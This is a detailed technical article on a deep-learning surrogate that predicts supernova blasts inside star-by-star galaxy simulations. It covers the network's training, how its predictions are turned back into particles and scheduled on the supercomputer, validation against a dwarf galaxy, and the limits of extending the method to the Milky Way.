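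The coarse grid no longer shows exactly where a filament lies. The upward path enlarges the grid step by step until it is back to 64 cells along each side. At every size, a skip connection copies the matching grid from the downward path to the upward path, so the network can combine the fine detail of the original cloud with the large-scale information from the coarser grids. Without skip connections, all the detail would have to pass through the smallest grid.

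U-Net suits this problem because the input and output have the same shape and much of the cold gas hardly changes in 100,000 years. But nothing about explosions is built into it. The input shows the gas before the star explodes, and none of the eight cubes marks the star, so the network has to learn from its examples that a blast always begins at the centre.

The U-Net also has no built-in constraint that makes it treat every direction the same way. If a cloud is rotated, its predicted shell should rotate with it, but the network can learn this only from its training examples. For an earlier network, the team added copies of each simulation with the axes flipped or reordered. The eight combinations of flips and six orders of the axes turned each simulation into 48 examples. The descriptions of the U-Net do not mention such copies.

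### Training and what the error measure leaves out

At first the weights are random and the predictions useless. The training program compares each prediction with the simulated result, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The error measure is the mean squared error, which for the eight cubes is

$$L = \frac{1}{8N_c}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\left(\hat{y}_{k,i}-y_{k,i}\right)^2$$

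where $N_c$ is the number of cells, $y_{k,i}$ the simulated value in cell $i$ of cube $k$, and $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ the predicted value.

For the network in the 2025 galaxy run, Hirashima and colleagues used a batch size of one, so the weights changed after every explosion. They trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, which makes 30,000 changes if each pass contains 300 explosions. The size of each change depends on Adam, a standard method that adapts the steps for each weight using its recent history, and on the learning rate, which was $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in the 2023 and 2024 papers. Small changes keep one unusual cloud from shifting the weights too far, although they make training take longer. The team stopped at 100 epochs because the error on validation data had levelled off. They did all the training on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

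Mean squared error is simple and keeps training stable, but it weights all cells and all cubes equally. A bubble of hot gas 10 parsecs in radius fills only about 2 percent of the cells, so the gas that matters most for feedback contributes little to the error. Six of the eight cubes describe velocity, so velocity gets three quarters of the weight. Mean squared error may also add to the blurring, because when the network can't predict exactly where a shell will be, it can lower its expected error by spreading the shell over the possible positions.

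More importantly, the formula does not include the gas's total energy or momentum, so a prediction can score well cell by cell and still have too little heat overall. Hirashima and colleagues found momentum harder to predict than heat, which they attribute to fewer cells having a large momentum than a large thermal energy.

A physics-informed neural network includes the equations of gas flow in its error measure, so that predictions are penalised for violating them. Hirashima and colleagues decided against using one for two reasons. A galaxy simulation combines gravity, gas flow, cooling and chemistry, which makes the full set of equations hard to build in, and the network would still have to advance in small time steps. The second reason is stronger, because the purpose of the surrogate model is to avoid small steps.

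### Turning the grid back into particles

The galaxy code can't use a grid, so the prediction has to become particles again. The code treats the predicted density $\hat\rho$ as a probability:

$$p(x,y,z) = \frac{\hat\rho(x,y,z)}{\sum_{x,y,z}\hat\rho(x,y,z)}$$

A cell with twice the density is twice as likely to receive a particle. To draw positions from this distribution, the code uses Gibbs sampling, which changes one coordinate at a time:

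1. Start from some cell $(x, y, z)$.
2. Keep $y$ and $z$ fixed, and draw a new $x$ according to the densities along that line of cells.
3. Keep the new $x$ and the old $z$ fixed, and draw a new $y$ in the same way.
4. Keep the new $x$ and $y$ fixed, and draw a new $z$. Place a particle in the resulting cell and go back to step 2.

The code discards the first 1,000 rounds so that the starting cell doesn't influence the result. It shifts each particle by a random distance of up to one cell width along each axis, which keeps particles from landing on top of each other. Each particle gets the temperature and velocity of its cell.

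The code stops generating particles when it has as many as it took out of the galaxy. Because the gas particles all have the same mass, this conserves the total mass exactly, even if the network's densities add up to slightly too much or too little. This assumes that hardly any gas enters or leaves the cube in 100,000 years, which is reasonable as long as the blast stays inside.

Random sampling adds noise, which affects the hot gas most. A bubble 10 parsecs in radius with 0.1 atoms per cubic centimetre contains about ten solar masses, so only about ten of the quarter of a million particles belong to it. By chance, the bubble will often get seven or thirteen instead, which changes its thermal energy. With 262,144 cells, a program could pick cells directly from the list of probabilities instead of using Gibbs sampling. Successive positions would then be independent, but the number of hot particles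 would still vary by chance.

The team therefore added a check on the energy. Using the training simulations, Hirashima and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the average density within 5 parsecs of the star before the explosion to the thermal energy of gas hotter than 10,000 kelvin afterwards. The code compares the sampled particles with this line and samples again until the two agree within 5 percent, which takes only a few attempts. It does not correct the momentum in this way. The line therefore largely sets the amount of heat, while the network mainly determines where it goes. Two clouds with the same central density get the same energy target, even if one has a wide gap through which the blast can escape.

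### From the first forecasts to the 2026 run

Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues (2023) introduced the team's first network, 3D-MIM, in *3D-Spatiotemporal Forecasting the Expansion of Supernova Shells Using Deep Learning*. They wanted only to identify in advance which particles a blast would reach, so that a separate group of processors could calculate those particles with short time steps. This required only the shape of the shell, so the network predicted density alone, on a grid of $32^3$ cells, each about 1.9 parsecs wide. It advanced in 20 steps of 7,000 years, each starting from the previous prediction, so errors can build up.

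The U-Net that followed in November 2023 replaced the calculation instead of just locating it. It predicted temperature and velocity as well as density, used cells half as wide, and covered the full 100,000 years in one step. This version also introduced Gibbs sampling. The 2024 and 2025 papers describe essentially the same method.

It is less certain which network the 5.4-trillion-particle run used. Gough calls its surrogate model new but doesn't describe any change. Hirashima's slides from February 2026 still show 300 training simulations with gas particles of one solar mass and a grid of $64^3$ cells spanning 60 parsecs. The result came nine months after the slides, so the team had time to train another network.

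A new network would make sense if the gas particles became much lighter. In the 2025 run, each had a mass of 0.75 solar masses, close to that of the particles in the training data. If the mass fell in proportion to the increase in the total number of particles, it would now be about 0.04 solar masses, and a cell of average density would hold more than 20 particles. The old network would then return gas smoothed over about a parsec, while the surrounding gas in the galaxy would have much finer structure.

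Hirashima and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that the next step should use a grid of $128^3$ cells and training particles of 0.1 solar masses. Each simulated explosion would need ten times as many particles and, by the $m^{5/6}$ rule, about seven times as many steps. That is roughly 70 times as much computation as before, but 400 such simulations would still take only about an hour on the whole of Fugaku.

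## Connecting the network to the running simulation

Hirashima's group runs the network on separate computers and inserts each prediction once the simulated galaxy reaches the time that prediction describes. If the galaxy code instead stopped to run the network whenever a star exploded, more than a hundred thousand processors would sit idle while one of them made the prediction. RIKEN's *AI-Driven High-Resolution Galaxy Simulations* calls the group's method the first use of deep learning during a run to speed up a star-by-star galaxy simulation.

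### Main nodes and pool nodes

A supercomputer consists of nodes, which are separate computers with their own memory and fast connections to each other. The simulation divides them into main nodes, which advance the simulation of the whole galaxy, and pool nodes, which only run the surrogate model. The largest run of 2025 had 148,896 main nodes and needed about 50 pool nodes, or 0.03 percent of the total.

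Hirashima and colleagues give this procedure for one step:

1. Find the stars that will explode during the coming step.
2. Copy the gas particles in a cube 60 parsecs wide around each of these stars, and send them to a pool node.
3. Advance the galaxy on the main nodes by one leapfrog step, without adding any energy from the explosions.
4. Receive any prediction that is now due, and replace the particles that have the same identity numbers.
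5. Divide the galaxy among the main nodes again, and move particles to their new nodes.
6. Form new stars, and heat or cool the gas.
7. Recompute the kernel sizes and gas forces.
8. Go back to the first item.

The code can identify in advance which stars will explode because it assigns each massive star a lifetime from a table. It uses a fixed timestep, whereas an ordinary code has to calculate the length of each step.

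If the gas around an exploding star has fewer than one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the main nodes calculate the blast directly instead of sending it to a pool node. They add the $10^{51}$ erg as heat to the 100 nearest gas particles. A blast in thin gas grows larger before it cools, so coarse particles can resolve it more easily.

### Keeping the step at 2,000 years

The explosions that the main nodes still calculate limit the fixed step. Hirashima and colleagues estimate how long sound takes to cross a gas particle that a supernova has just heated:

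$$t_{\rm SN} \simeq 1{,}300\ \text{years} \times \left(\frac{m}{1\ M_\odot}\right)^{5/6}\left(\frac{100\ \text{cm}^{-3}}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $m$ is the particle's mass, $M_\odot$ the mass of the Sun and $n$ the number of hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre. They first used the method in a dwarf galaxy, a small galaxy with about 40 million solar masses of gas, where each gas particle had four solar masses. At one atom per cubic centimetre the formula gives about 20,000 years, and they set the step to a tenth of that.

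They then checked the 2,000-year step against the Courant condition. At any moment, an average of only 0.08 gas particles out of roughly 10 million needed a shorter step, and the shortest step needed was 1,400 years. Cooling was a slightly bigger problem, because about 0.5 percent of the gas dense enough to form stars cooled faster than the step could follow.

The Milky Way simulation of 2025 kept the 2,000-year step although its gas particles were much lighter, at 0.75 solar masses. At one atom per cubic centimetre, the formula gives these particles a crossing time of about 4,700 years, so the same rule would require a step of about 470 years. The 2,000-year step is still shorter than the crossing time, but it leaves much less margin than the rule requires. It does satisfy the rule in gas with 0.001 atoms per cubic centimetre, typical of the bubbles left by earlier supernovae.

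With gas particles of 0.04 solar masses, the crossing time at the density limit would be about 400 years, so a 2,000-year step would break the Courant condition. A simulation that fine would need either a shorter step or a network that also handles explosions in thinner gas. Those blasts spread farther, so that network would need a larger cube.

The fixed step also removes the waiting described earlier, because all particles now advance together. In the dwarf galaxy, Hirashima gives typical steps of about 100 years without the network and 2,000 with it, but the total number of steps fell only by a factor of four, which cut the run from eight months to two. This is probably because a small galaxy has quiet periods between supernovae, when an ordinary code can also take longer steps. A galaxy like the Milky Way almost always has a recent explosion somewhere.

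### How many predictions are pending at once

A prediction covers 100,000 years, so with a 2,000-year step it returns after 50 steps. The first pool node handles every explosion in step 1, the second handles those in step 2, and so on. By the time the fiftieth has received its gas, the first is due to return its results and can start again. The number of pool nodes therefore depends on the length of the step rather than the number of supernovae, and a 500-year step would require 200 nodes.

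The number of supernovae determines how much work each pool node has. Roland Diehl and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the Milky Way has 1.9 core-collapse supernovae (explosions of massive stars) per century, with an uncertainty of 1.1. They based this on gamma rays from radioactive aluminium, which massive stars produce. At that rate, the numbers would be:

| Supernovae per century | Explosions in one 2,000-year step | Explosions in 100,000 years |
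|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 800 |
| 1.9 | 38 | 1,900 |
| 3.0 | 60 | 3,000 |

The last column is the number of predictions pending at once if every explosion goes to a pool node. The real number is lower, because many stars explode in thin gas.

In the largest run of 2025, one step took about 20 seconds, so a pool node had about 1,000 seconds to finish. If each prediction takes five seconds, including the conversion to a grid and back, 38 of them take 190 seconds. The pool nodes should therefore keep up easily, even at the highest supernova rate in the range.

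However, that run was too short to use any of its own predictions. RIKEN's *The simulated Milky Way* (2025) gives its length as 10,000 years, which is five steps. It tested the code's speed but not the effect of putting predicted gas back into a galaxy of that size. The evidence for that part of the method comes from smaller simulations, mainly the dwarf galaxy simulation, which covered hundreds of millions of years.

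### What the delay changes

While a prediction is pending, the original gas stays on the main nodes and keeps moving as if the star had not exploded. Then, in a single step, perhaps a quarter of a million particles get new positions, velocities and temperatures. The new state describes the gas 100,000 years after the explosion and arrives at exactly that time, so it is not out of date.

The delay matters only if the blast should have affected something in the meantime. Gas outside the cube is mostly unaffected by the delay. A blast wave travels faster than sound, so the gas ahead of it does not react until the wave arrives, and the shell is usually still well inside the cube when the prediction returns. Near the density limit, the shell can reach the cube's faces before then, and the gas just outside is pushed less than it should be.

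The sudden replacement could also create false pressure waves at the edge of the cube. Hirashima and colleagues tested this with a single explosion. They followed it for 300,000 years after the predicted particles had returned, and the shell continued to expand smoothly.

While a prediction is pending, some gas inside the cube can turn into stars even though the blast should already have swept it away. In the dwarf galaxy, about 2 percent of dense gas became stars per dynamical time, which is roughly the time gravity takes to rearrange the gas. At 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, that time is about 700,000 years, so about 0.3 percent of the gas would form stars before the prediction returns. The error is small, but the code still needs a rule for returned gas particles that have already become stars in the simulation. Keeping both the star and the gas particle would count the same mass twice.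 Hirashima and colleagues do not describe this case.

Galactic rotation has a larger effect. Gas near the Sun's orbit travels at roughly 220 km/s, or about 22 parsecs in 100,000 years, more than a third of the cube's width. The code therefore has to insert the prediction at the gas's new position rather than the explosion site. It also has to subtract the gas's shared motion before running the network, because the training clouds did not orbit a galaxy. Both corrections are simple and the code presumably makes them, though Hirashima and colleagues do not describe them. A mistake here would be harder to notice in a dwarf galaxy, which rotates several times more slowly.

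### Gas that crosses the faces of the cube

The assumption that hardly any gas enters or leaves the cube is only roughly true. Gas moving at 10 km/s relative to the cube travels about one parsec in 100,000 years. If half the gas near each face moves outward at that speed, about 5 percent of the particles leave, and a similar number enter.

Replacing particles by identity number keeps the total mass correct even then. A particle that has drifted out goes back into the cube, while one that has drifted in stays and overlaps with the predicted gas. The resulting density error is in a layer about one parsec thick along the cube's faces, far from the star. The assumption fails for hot gas from an older explosion nearby, which can move at least ten times as fast.

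The identity numbers raise another problem, because Gibbs sampling ignores the particles' old positions. Unless the code matches each new position to a nearby old particle, a particle from one side of the cube can reappear on the other. If it keeps its carbon and iron, the replacement mixes elements through the gas over tens of parsecs. This mixing hardly affects the blast, but it matters for a project that aims to trace where the elements go.

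### Overlapping explosions

Two cubes overlap if their centres are less than 60 parsecs apart along each axis. If 1,900 pending explosions were spread evenly through a disk 10,000 parsecs in radius and 200 parsecs thick, the cube around a new explosion would have about a 5 percent chance of overlapping with one of theirs.

Real supernovae are spread very unevenly, because massive stars form in clusters and die young. About one star explodes for every 100 solar masses of stars formed, and a cluster's explosions occur over roughly 35 million years. A cluster of 10,000 solar masses therefore has one about every 350,000 years, and the chance that another follows during the 100,000 years a prediction is pending is about one in four. In a cluster ten times as massive, about three more would typically follow in that time.

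Hirashima and colleagues rely on the density limit to handle clusters. The network predicts the first explosion, which leaves a bubble with 0.0001 to 0.01 atoms per cubic centimetre. This is below the density limit, so when later stars explode inside the bubble, the main nodes calculate those blasts directly.

This only works once the first prediction has returned. Until then, the main nodes still have the dense, undisturbed gas around the cluster. Suppose one star explodes now and another explodes 40,000 years later, 10 parsecs away:

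- At step 0, the main nodes send the gas around the first star to a pool node.
- At step 20, the second star explodes. The gas around it is still dense, so the code sends a second cube, which contains no trace of the first blast.
- At step 50, the first prediction returns and creates a hot bubble.
- At step 70, the second prediction returns. It replaces many of the same particles with gas that has experienced only the second explosion.

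If the code follows the published procedure literally, the second replacement erases much of the first blast. Hirashima and colleagues do not describe a rule that prevents this. The code could wait to send the second cube until the first prediction has returned, but this would delay the second blast. Another option is to train a network on pairs of explosions, though that would require many more simulations because the distance and delay between them can vary.

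The missing energy could affect the whole galaxy. Repeated explosions in the same place help to drive gas out of a galaxy, so losing some of them would weaken feedback where it is strongest. The loss was evidently not severe in the dwarf galaxy, because it still formed superbubbles, the large cavities that clusters of supernovae create. A galaxy with more massive star clusters would be a harder test.

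Direct calculation also has a weakness, because a young bubble contains too few particles to receive all the energy. A bubble 15 parsecs in radius with 0.01 atoms per cubic centimetre contains only three or four solar masses, or about five particles of 0.75 solar masses. Most of the 100 particles that receive the energy are therefore in the surrounding shell, where the gas is dense and cools quickly. Giving more energy to the nearest particles, as the code does, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

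### Running the network on CPUs or GPUs

Neural networks usually run on GPUs, but Hirashima and colleagues ran this one on ordinary processors (CPUs) in the 2025 simulations. The particle data was in CPU memory, and they were concerned that moving it to GPUs and back could become a new bottleneck. Fugaku also has no GPUs. They rewrote the prediction code in C++ and optimised it with two software packages, ONNX for the x86 processors common in servers and SoftNeuro for Fugaku's Arm processors.

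Running the network on a fast GPU would have helped little, because each prediction isn't needed until 50 steps later. On Miyabi, a Japanese supercomputer with NVIDIA GPUs, the 2025 code used the GPUs only to calculate gravity.

In February 2026, Hirashima described work on moving the code to GPUs with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and SYCL, an open standard that works with GPUs from several manufacturers. Gough mentions both CPUs and GPUs in describing the 5.4-trillion-particle simulation but does not say which ran the network. Keeping the network on CPUs would avoid the need to adapt it to GPUs from three manufacturers.

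Lighter particles might also leave the pool nodes with less spare time. If each gas particle has 0.04 solar masses, a cube contains almost 20 times as many particles as in 2025. If the conversion time grows in proportion to their number, converting them to a grid and back could take a minute or more instead of a few seconds. Handling 38 explosions would then take longer than the 1,000 seconds available in 2025, and the team would need more pool nodes, a faster conversion or GPUs for this part too.

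### Using the method in other fields

Hirashima and colleagues suggest that similar methods could work for weather, climate, turbulence, black hole accretion (the flow of gas into a black hole) and the formation of large-scale structure in the universe. RIKEN also suggests ocean science. So far, the group has demonstrated the method only on supernovae in galaxies.

Supernovae suit the method unusually well. Each one is a brief event in a small region, and the code can identify it before it begins. The events are similar enough for a network to learn from a few hundred simulations, and most of them do not overlap. The prediction also ends with ordinary gas that the main code can continue to calculate. The timescales have to satisfy

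$$\Delta t_{\rm event} \ll \Delta t_{\rm global} \le \tau < t_{\rm exit}$$

where $\Delta t_{\rm event}$ is the step that a direct calculation of the event needs, $\Delta t_{\rm global}$ the step for everything else, $\tau$ the time that the prediction covers, and $t_{\rm exit}$ the time when the event begins to affect its surroundings outside the cut-out region. For a supernova in gas with 50 atoms per cubic centimetre, these are about 100, 2,000, 100,000 and more than 500,000 years.

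Weather rarely meets the last condition. A thunderstorm is local and needs fine detail, but winds constantly carry moist air in and out of it, and its pressure waves can cross a region 100 kilometres wide in about five minutes. A network that returned its result an hour later would leave the surrounding weather wrong in the meantime, so it would have to exchange data with the main model almost continuously. It could still save computing time, but it could not work separately as the pool nodes do.

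With black hole accretion, by contrast, gas near the black hole moves fast for as long as accretion continues, so the simulation needs short steps throughout. The gas also emits radiation that travels outward at the speed of light. A network could replace the calculation of this inner region, but it would have to do so the whole time, passing matter and energy across the region's boundary at every step.

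## Checking the network's predictions

Hirashima's group first compared the network's predictions with simulations of single explosions. They then simulated a whole dwarf galaxy twice, once with the network and once without it, to see whether small errors in each explosion add up over hundreds of millions of years. The team that built the network ran all of these tests.

### Single explosions

The University of Tokyo's *Deep learning speeds up galactic calculations* (2023) shows a prediction by the team's earlier network, 3D-MIM, beside a conventional simulation and describes the match in the caption as close enough. Such a picture shows that the shell has roughly the right shape, but not whether it has the right energy and momentum, which matter for a galaxy.

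Hirashima and colleagues tested the U-Net on 100 simulated explosions that they had kept out of the training set. They compared the thermal energy and outward momentum of the gas after 100,000 years with the network's values. They also repeated every explosion with particles of 10 solar masses, ten times as heavy as in the original, and checked whether the network or this coarser simulation came closer to the original. They couldn't rely on checking that energy was conserved, because the gas radiates energy away even in an accurate simulation.

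The network predicted both thermal energy and momentum more accurately than the coarse simulations did. Its thermal energies scattered around the right values, while the coarse simulations consistently lost too much heat. For momentum, the network was only slightly better, according to the 2023 paper. In the 2024 study, Hirashima and colleagues again found that the coarse simulations gave too little momentum.

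Random errors in the predicted energy do much less harm than a consistent loss, because they mostly average out. If each explosion has a random error of 20 percent, the average over 1,000 explosions is wrong by less than 1 percent. But if every explosion loses 20 percent of its energy, the total energy that supernovae give the galaxy is also 20 percent too low.

A rule from Smith and colleagues explains the coarse simulations' losses. At least three resolution elements should fit within the radius where the dense shell forms. At 45 atoms per cubic centimetre, the average in the training clouds, that radius is about 5 parsecs. Gas elements of one solar mass are about 1 parsec wide at this density, so five fit. Elements of 10 solar masses are about 2 parsecs wide, so only two or three fit.

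The result for thermal energy is good partly because the code's energy check largely sets the amount of heat. Momentum is the stricter test because nothing corrects it, and in the 2023 results the network has a smaller advantage for momentum than for thermal energy.

The coarse simulations are also a weak baseline because they rely on heat alone. Modellers using particles of 10 solar masses would normally inject the final momentum in dense gas. Hirashima and colleagues did not include that method in the comparison, so it does not show that the network is more accurate than the method it would replace.

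The network's advantage over the coarse simulations is clearer in the structure of the gas. It places the lopsided shell and the hot bubble correctly, and its gas moves in the right direction on each side of the star. The coarse simulations don't resolve the thin, dense shell. The network also blurs the shell, and it predicts the tangled motions near the centre less accurately.

### A dwarf galaxy with and without the network

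RIKEN's *AI vs Supercomputers round 1* (2025) calls the galaxy comparison the first study of its kind. Hirashima and colleagues published the comparison in *The Astrophysical Journal* in 2025 and named the combination of the galaxy code and the network ASURA-FDPS-ML. They used a dwarf galaxy with a total mass of $2 \times 10^{10}$ solar masses, nearly all of it dark matter. It had 40 million solar masses of gas in 10 million particles, and 20 million solar masses of stars. The gas contained a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements.

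Both new runs started from another group's simulation, which had already run for 500 million years, so the gas had a realistic mixture of clouds and bubbles. The starting state left out the massive stars that had formed in that simulation. Because there were no supernovae at first, both runs began with an artificial burst of star formation that lasted about 80 million years.

One run calculated every explosion directly, with time steps set by the Courant condition. The other used the network in gas denser than one atom per cubic centimetre and a fixed step of 2,000 years. These are the main results:

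| Quantity | Direct calculation | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass of stars formed | Reference | Same within a few percent |
| Gas density where stars explode (atoms per cubic centimetre) | Peaks near 0.001 and 1,000 | One main peak near 0.001 |
| Average outflow speed 10,000 parsecs from the disk | 100 km/s | 77 km/s |
| Outflow momentum at that height (solar masses × kiloparsecs per year) | 0.0036 | 0.0025 |
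| Run time | 8 months | 2 months |

The direct run formed more stars early on, and the network run formed more later. Hirashima and colleagues say the small difference in the total is no larger than the variation other groups have found between repeated runs of the same galaxy. Some variation is unavoidable because the code picks the masses of new stars at random, and these masses determine when and where stars explode.

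The gas also has nearly the same distribution of density and temperature in both runs, averaged over 15 moments across 300 million years. In each run, it divides into hot thin gas, warm gas of intermediate density and cold dense gas. The network run has a somewhat wider spread of unstable gas between these phases, at densities from 0.01 to 100 atoms per cubic centimetre, but the mass involved is negligible.

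Outflows are harder to reproduce, but in both runs, as in other simulations of galactic winds, cool gas carries most of the mass and hot gas most of the energy. The mass outflow at 10,000 parsecs from the disk is sometimes a tenth of what it is at 1,000 parsecs, because much of the cool gas has fallen back. The energy outflow drops by only about half.

The size of the difference between the two runs follows from how Hirashima and colleagues define the outflow. They add up the gas particles moving away from the disk within a slab of thickness $\Delta z$:

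$$\dot{M}_{\rm out} = \frac{1}{\Delta z}\sum_i m_i v_{z,i}, \qquad \eta_m = \frac{\dot{M}_{\rm out}}{\overline{\rm SFR}}$$

Here $m_i$ is a particle's mass, $v_{z,i}$ its speed away from the disk, $\overline{\rm SFR}$ the average star formation rate and $\eta_m$ the mass loading factor. The sum is the momentum given in the table, which is 31 percent lower with the network. The "roughly half" in the paper's text doesn't match its own figures. The two runs formed almost the same mass of stars, so the mass loading factor at this height should also be about 30 percent lower.

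Hirashima and colleagues suggest this could be a sampling effect, because only about 200 particles are in the outflow at that height at any moment. Counting noise for 200 particles is about 7 percent, and averaging over hundreds of millions of years reduces it to one or two percent, which is too small to explain this on its own. Chance could still contribute, because outflows come in bursts and a few strong bursts can dominate the average. Repeating each run several times would show how much the average varies by chance.

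Their other explanation is that the network has difficulty predicting the momentum of hot gas. This seems more likely to me than a sampling effect alone, since momentum was also the network's weaker point in the single explosions.

The direct run may be less accurate than the run with the network for the densities at which stars explode. At 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, the dense shell forms only about 1.2 parsecs from the star. The galaxy's gas particles of four solar masses are about 0.5 parsecs wide at that density, so only two fit within that radius, compared with three or four particles of one solar mass. The direct run therefore probably loses too much heat in dense clouds, which leaves the gas in place when the next star explodes. The network learned from explosions simulated with particles of one solar mass, so its blasts clear the clouds better.

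A direct run with gas particles of one solar mass could test this explanation. It would need four times as many particles and, by the $m^{5/6}$ rule, about three times as many steps, so it would take roughly eight years on the same machine. It may still be feasible, because Hirashima and colleagues list another group's 2023 simulation of a dwarf galaxy at that resolution.

The galaxy comparison is also a limited test of the network. In the network run, most supernovae seem to have occurred in thin gas, where the main nodes calculate the blast directly, as they do in the other run. Part of the agreement therefore comes from code that the two runs share.

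In their 2025 paper on the Milky Way, Hirashima and colleagues write that the new scheme cannot be distinguished from conventional simulations. This claim is fair for star formation and the disk's appearance, but too strong for the distant outflow and the places where stars explode.

### How much conventional codes disagree

A 30 percent difference in outflow is hard to judge without knowing how well conventional codes agree with each other. *Code Comparison in Galaxy Scale Simulations with Resolved Supernova Feedback* (Hu, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compares simulations of a similar dwarf galaxy run with four codes. GADGET, GIZMO and AREPO have resolution elements that move with the gas, while RAMSES divides space into fixed cells. All four used the same rules for cooling, star formation and supernovae, and calculated each explosion directly rather than with a neural network. Each gas element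 in the first three codes had a mass of about 12.5 Suns, and the smallest cells in RAMSES were 3.5 parsecs wide.

The table gives time averages, with outflows measured 10,000 parsecs from the disk. The energy loading factor is the energy that the outflow carries divided by the energy that supernovae release.

| Code | Star formation (solar masses per year) | Mass loading factor | Energy loading factor |
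|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET | 0.0034 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| AREPO | 0.0011 | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| GIZMO | 0.0031 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| RAMSES | 0.0031 | 0.17 | 0.0015 |

The mass loading factor in AREPO is 32 times that in RAMSES, and the energy loading factor is 100 times as high. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how the two types of code treat a cloud that collapses below the resolution limit, and neither treatment is necessarily correct. In the codes with moving elements, including AREPO, the gas keeps collapsing, forms many stars close together and later produces clusters of supernovae. In RAMSES, the smallest cell size stops the collapse, so supernovae are more scattered and drive weaker outflows.

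Even codes that treat collapse similarly give different results. GIZMO's mass loading factor is four to five times lower than that of AREPO or GADGET, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why.

The network changes the outflow far less than switching to a different conventional code would. But the network comparison held the rest of the code fixed, so it should show much closer agreement than a comparison of four separate codes. The network's error also adds to the uncertainty from the choice of code. If every explosion has slightly too little momentum, simulating a larger galaxy will not average out that error.

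Hu and colleagues also made massive stars explode immediately after forming instead of 10 million years later, which prevented supernovae from clustering. In GIZMO, the star formation rate fell by less than half, but the mass loading factor fell by a factor of 100. The distribution of gas density and temperature stayed broadly similar apart from a loss of hot, thin gas. A surrogate could therefore reproduce star formation within a few percent and still get the outflow badly wrong. This makes the outflow comparison, despite its 30 percent difference, better evidence for the network than the closer match in star formation.

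Hirashima and colleagues also compared their results with a simulation of the same dwarf galaxy that Ulrich Steinwandel (a co-author of the validation study) and Jared Goldberg ran with a mesh-free code. Star formation and outflows agree well overall. However, the hot wind 1,000 parsecs from the disk moves at about the speed of sound or slightly faster in the team's runs both with and without the network, but slightly slower than sound in other groups' simulations. The cause must therefore lie elsewhere in the team's code, probably in how it heats and cools gas.

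### From a dwarf galaxy to the Milky Way

The dwarf galaxy differs from the Milky Way in nearly every property that affects a supernova:

| Property | Dwarf galaxy in the test | Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass (solar masses) | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Gas (solar masses) | $4 \times 10^{7}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Stars (solar masses) | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
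| Heavy elements (Sun = 1) | 0.1 | About 1 near the Sun, more in the centre |
| Supernovae in 100,000 years | About 3 | About 1,900 |
| Mass of one gas particle (solar masses) | 4 | 0.75 in the 2025 run |
| Time simulated | 500 million years | 10,000 years in the 2025 run |

The supernova figure for the dwarf assumes a star formation rate of 0.003 solar masses per year, as in most of Hu's runs, and one supernova for every 100 solar masses of stars.

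Particle mass is the only difference that favours the Milky Way run, because the run's 0.75 solar masses is much closer than four solar masses to the particle mass in the training simulations.

Gas in the Milky Way's central few hundred parsecs averages around 10,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, ten times the highest density the network was trained on. Gas this dense would collapse under gravity in roughly 300,000 years, so the assumption that cold gas hardly moves during the 100,000 years covered by a prediction no longer holds.

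A blast in gas with more heavy elements cools earlier and ends with less momentum. In a formula that Denis Cioffi, Christopher McKee and Edmund Bertschinger published in 1988, the final momentum is proportional to $Z^{-3/14}$, where $Z$ is the proportion of heavy elements. A tenfold increase in $Z$ reduces the momentum by about 40 percent. Hirashima and colleagues used gas with a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements when they tested how particle mass affects a single explosion. If the training clouds had the same composition, the network would consistently give explosions near the Sun too much momentum, and the error would not average out. The network could not adjust for this, because heavy elements are not among its inputs.

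The whole dwarf galaxy had only about three supernovae per 100,000 years, so predictions seldom overlapped. The Milky Way has more massive star clusters and hundreds of times as many supernovae. Hu and colleagues found that the first supernovae in a cluster explode in cold, dense gas and clear it away, so later ones explode in gas with about 0.001 atoms per cubic centimetre. Hot gas appeared only in clusters with more than about 20 supernovae. The network handles the early explosions, and the main nodes calculate the later ones directly. The network's errors still affect how well all the later explosions drive an outflow, because the early ones clear the gas around them.

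Gas leaving the dwarf galaxy at 100 km/s can travel far from the disk, but the Milky Way's gravity is stronger. Near the Sun, gas needs about 550 km/s to escape, so only the fastest hot gas gets away and most of the rest returns to the disk. An error in the speed of the hot gas would change where in the Milky Way the heavy elements end up.

### Why a network can fail outside its training range

Many sets of weights can fit the training examples almost equally well but produce different predictions for conditions the examples don't cover. The equations of gas flow apply at any density, but the network has learned their results only within a certain range of densities.

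For their energy check in 2023, Hirashima and colleagues related the gas density around the star to the heat left after 100,000 years with two straight lines that met at 300 atoms per cubic centimetre. In 2024 they used a single line. Both fits can describe the training explosions reasonably well, but they would generally give different energies if extended to 10,000 atoms per cubic centimetre. A U-Net has vastly more adjustable numbers than a straight line, so it can go wrong in more ways.

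The network also gives no warning when this happens, because it returns a complete cube of gas for any input. The energy check cannot detect the error because the line comes from the same training explosions. A galaxy code could guard against this by comparing each cube's density and composition with the training range and using a momentum recipe when they fall outside it. Another common safeguard is to train several networks from different random starting weights and treat their predictions as unreliable where they disagree strongly.

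### Checking the full-size run

No direct calculation exists to check the Milky Way run, because the network is what makes a run of that size affordable. Hirashima and colleagues estimated the cost of a conventional run from the published speed of GIZMO, which needed 0.0125 hours to simulate a million years with 150 million particles. Raising the number of particles to 300 billion multiplies the work per step by 2,000 and the number of steps by the cube root of 2,000:

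$$0.0125\ \text{hours} \times 2{,}000^{4/3} \approx 315\ \text{hours}$$

At 315 hours per million years, simulating a billion years would take 36 years. Simulating even 100 million years, roughly the minimum needed to show how outflows develop, would take more than three and a half years.

Fugaku could do a much shorter direct run, simulating 100,000 years in under three hours with 200-year steps that take 20 seconds each. That is long enough for the first predictions to return. The run would show whether the code puts the gas back correctly, but not how well the network predicts explosions in realistic gas. The gas in a newly built model galaxy is too smooth, and it takes hundreds of millions of years to develop realistic clouds and bubbles.

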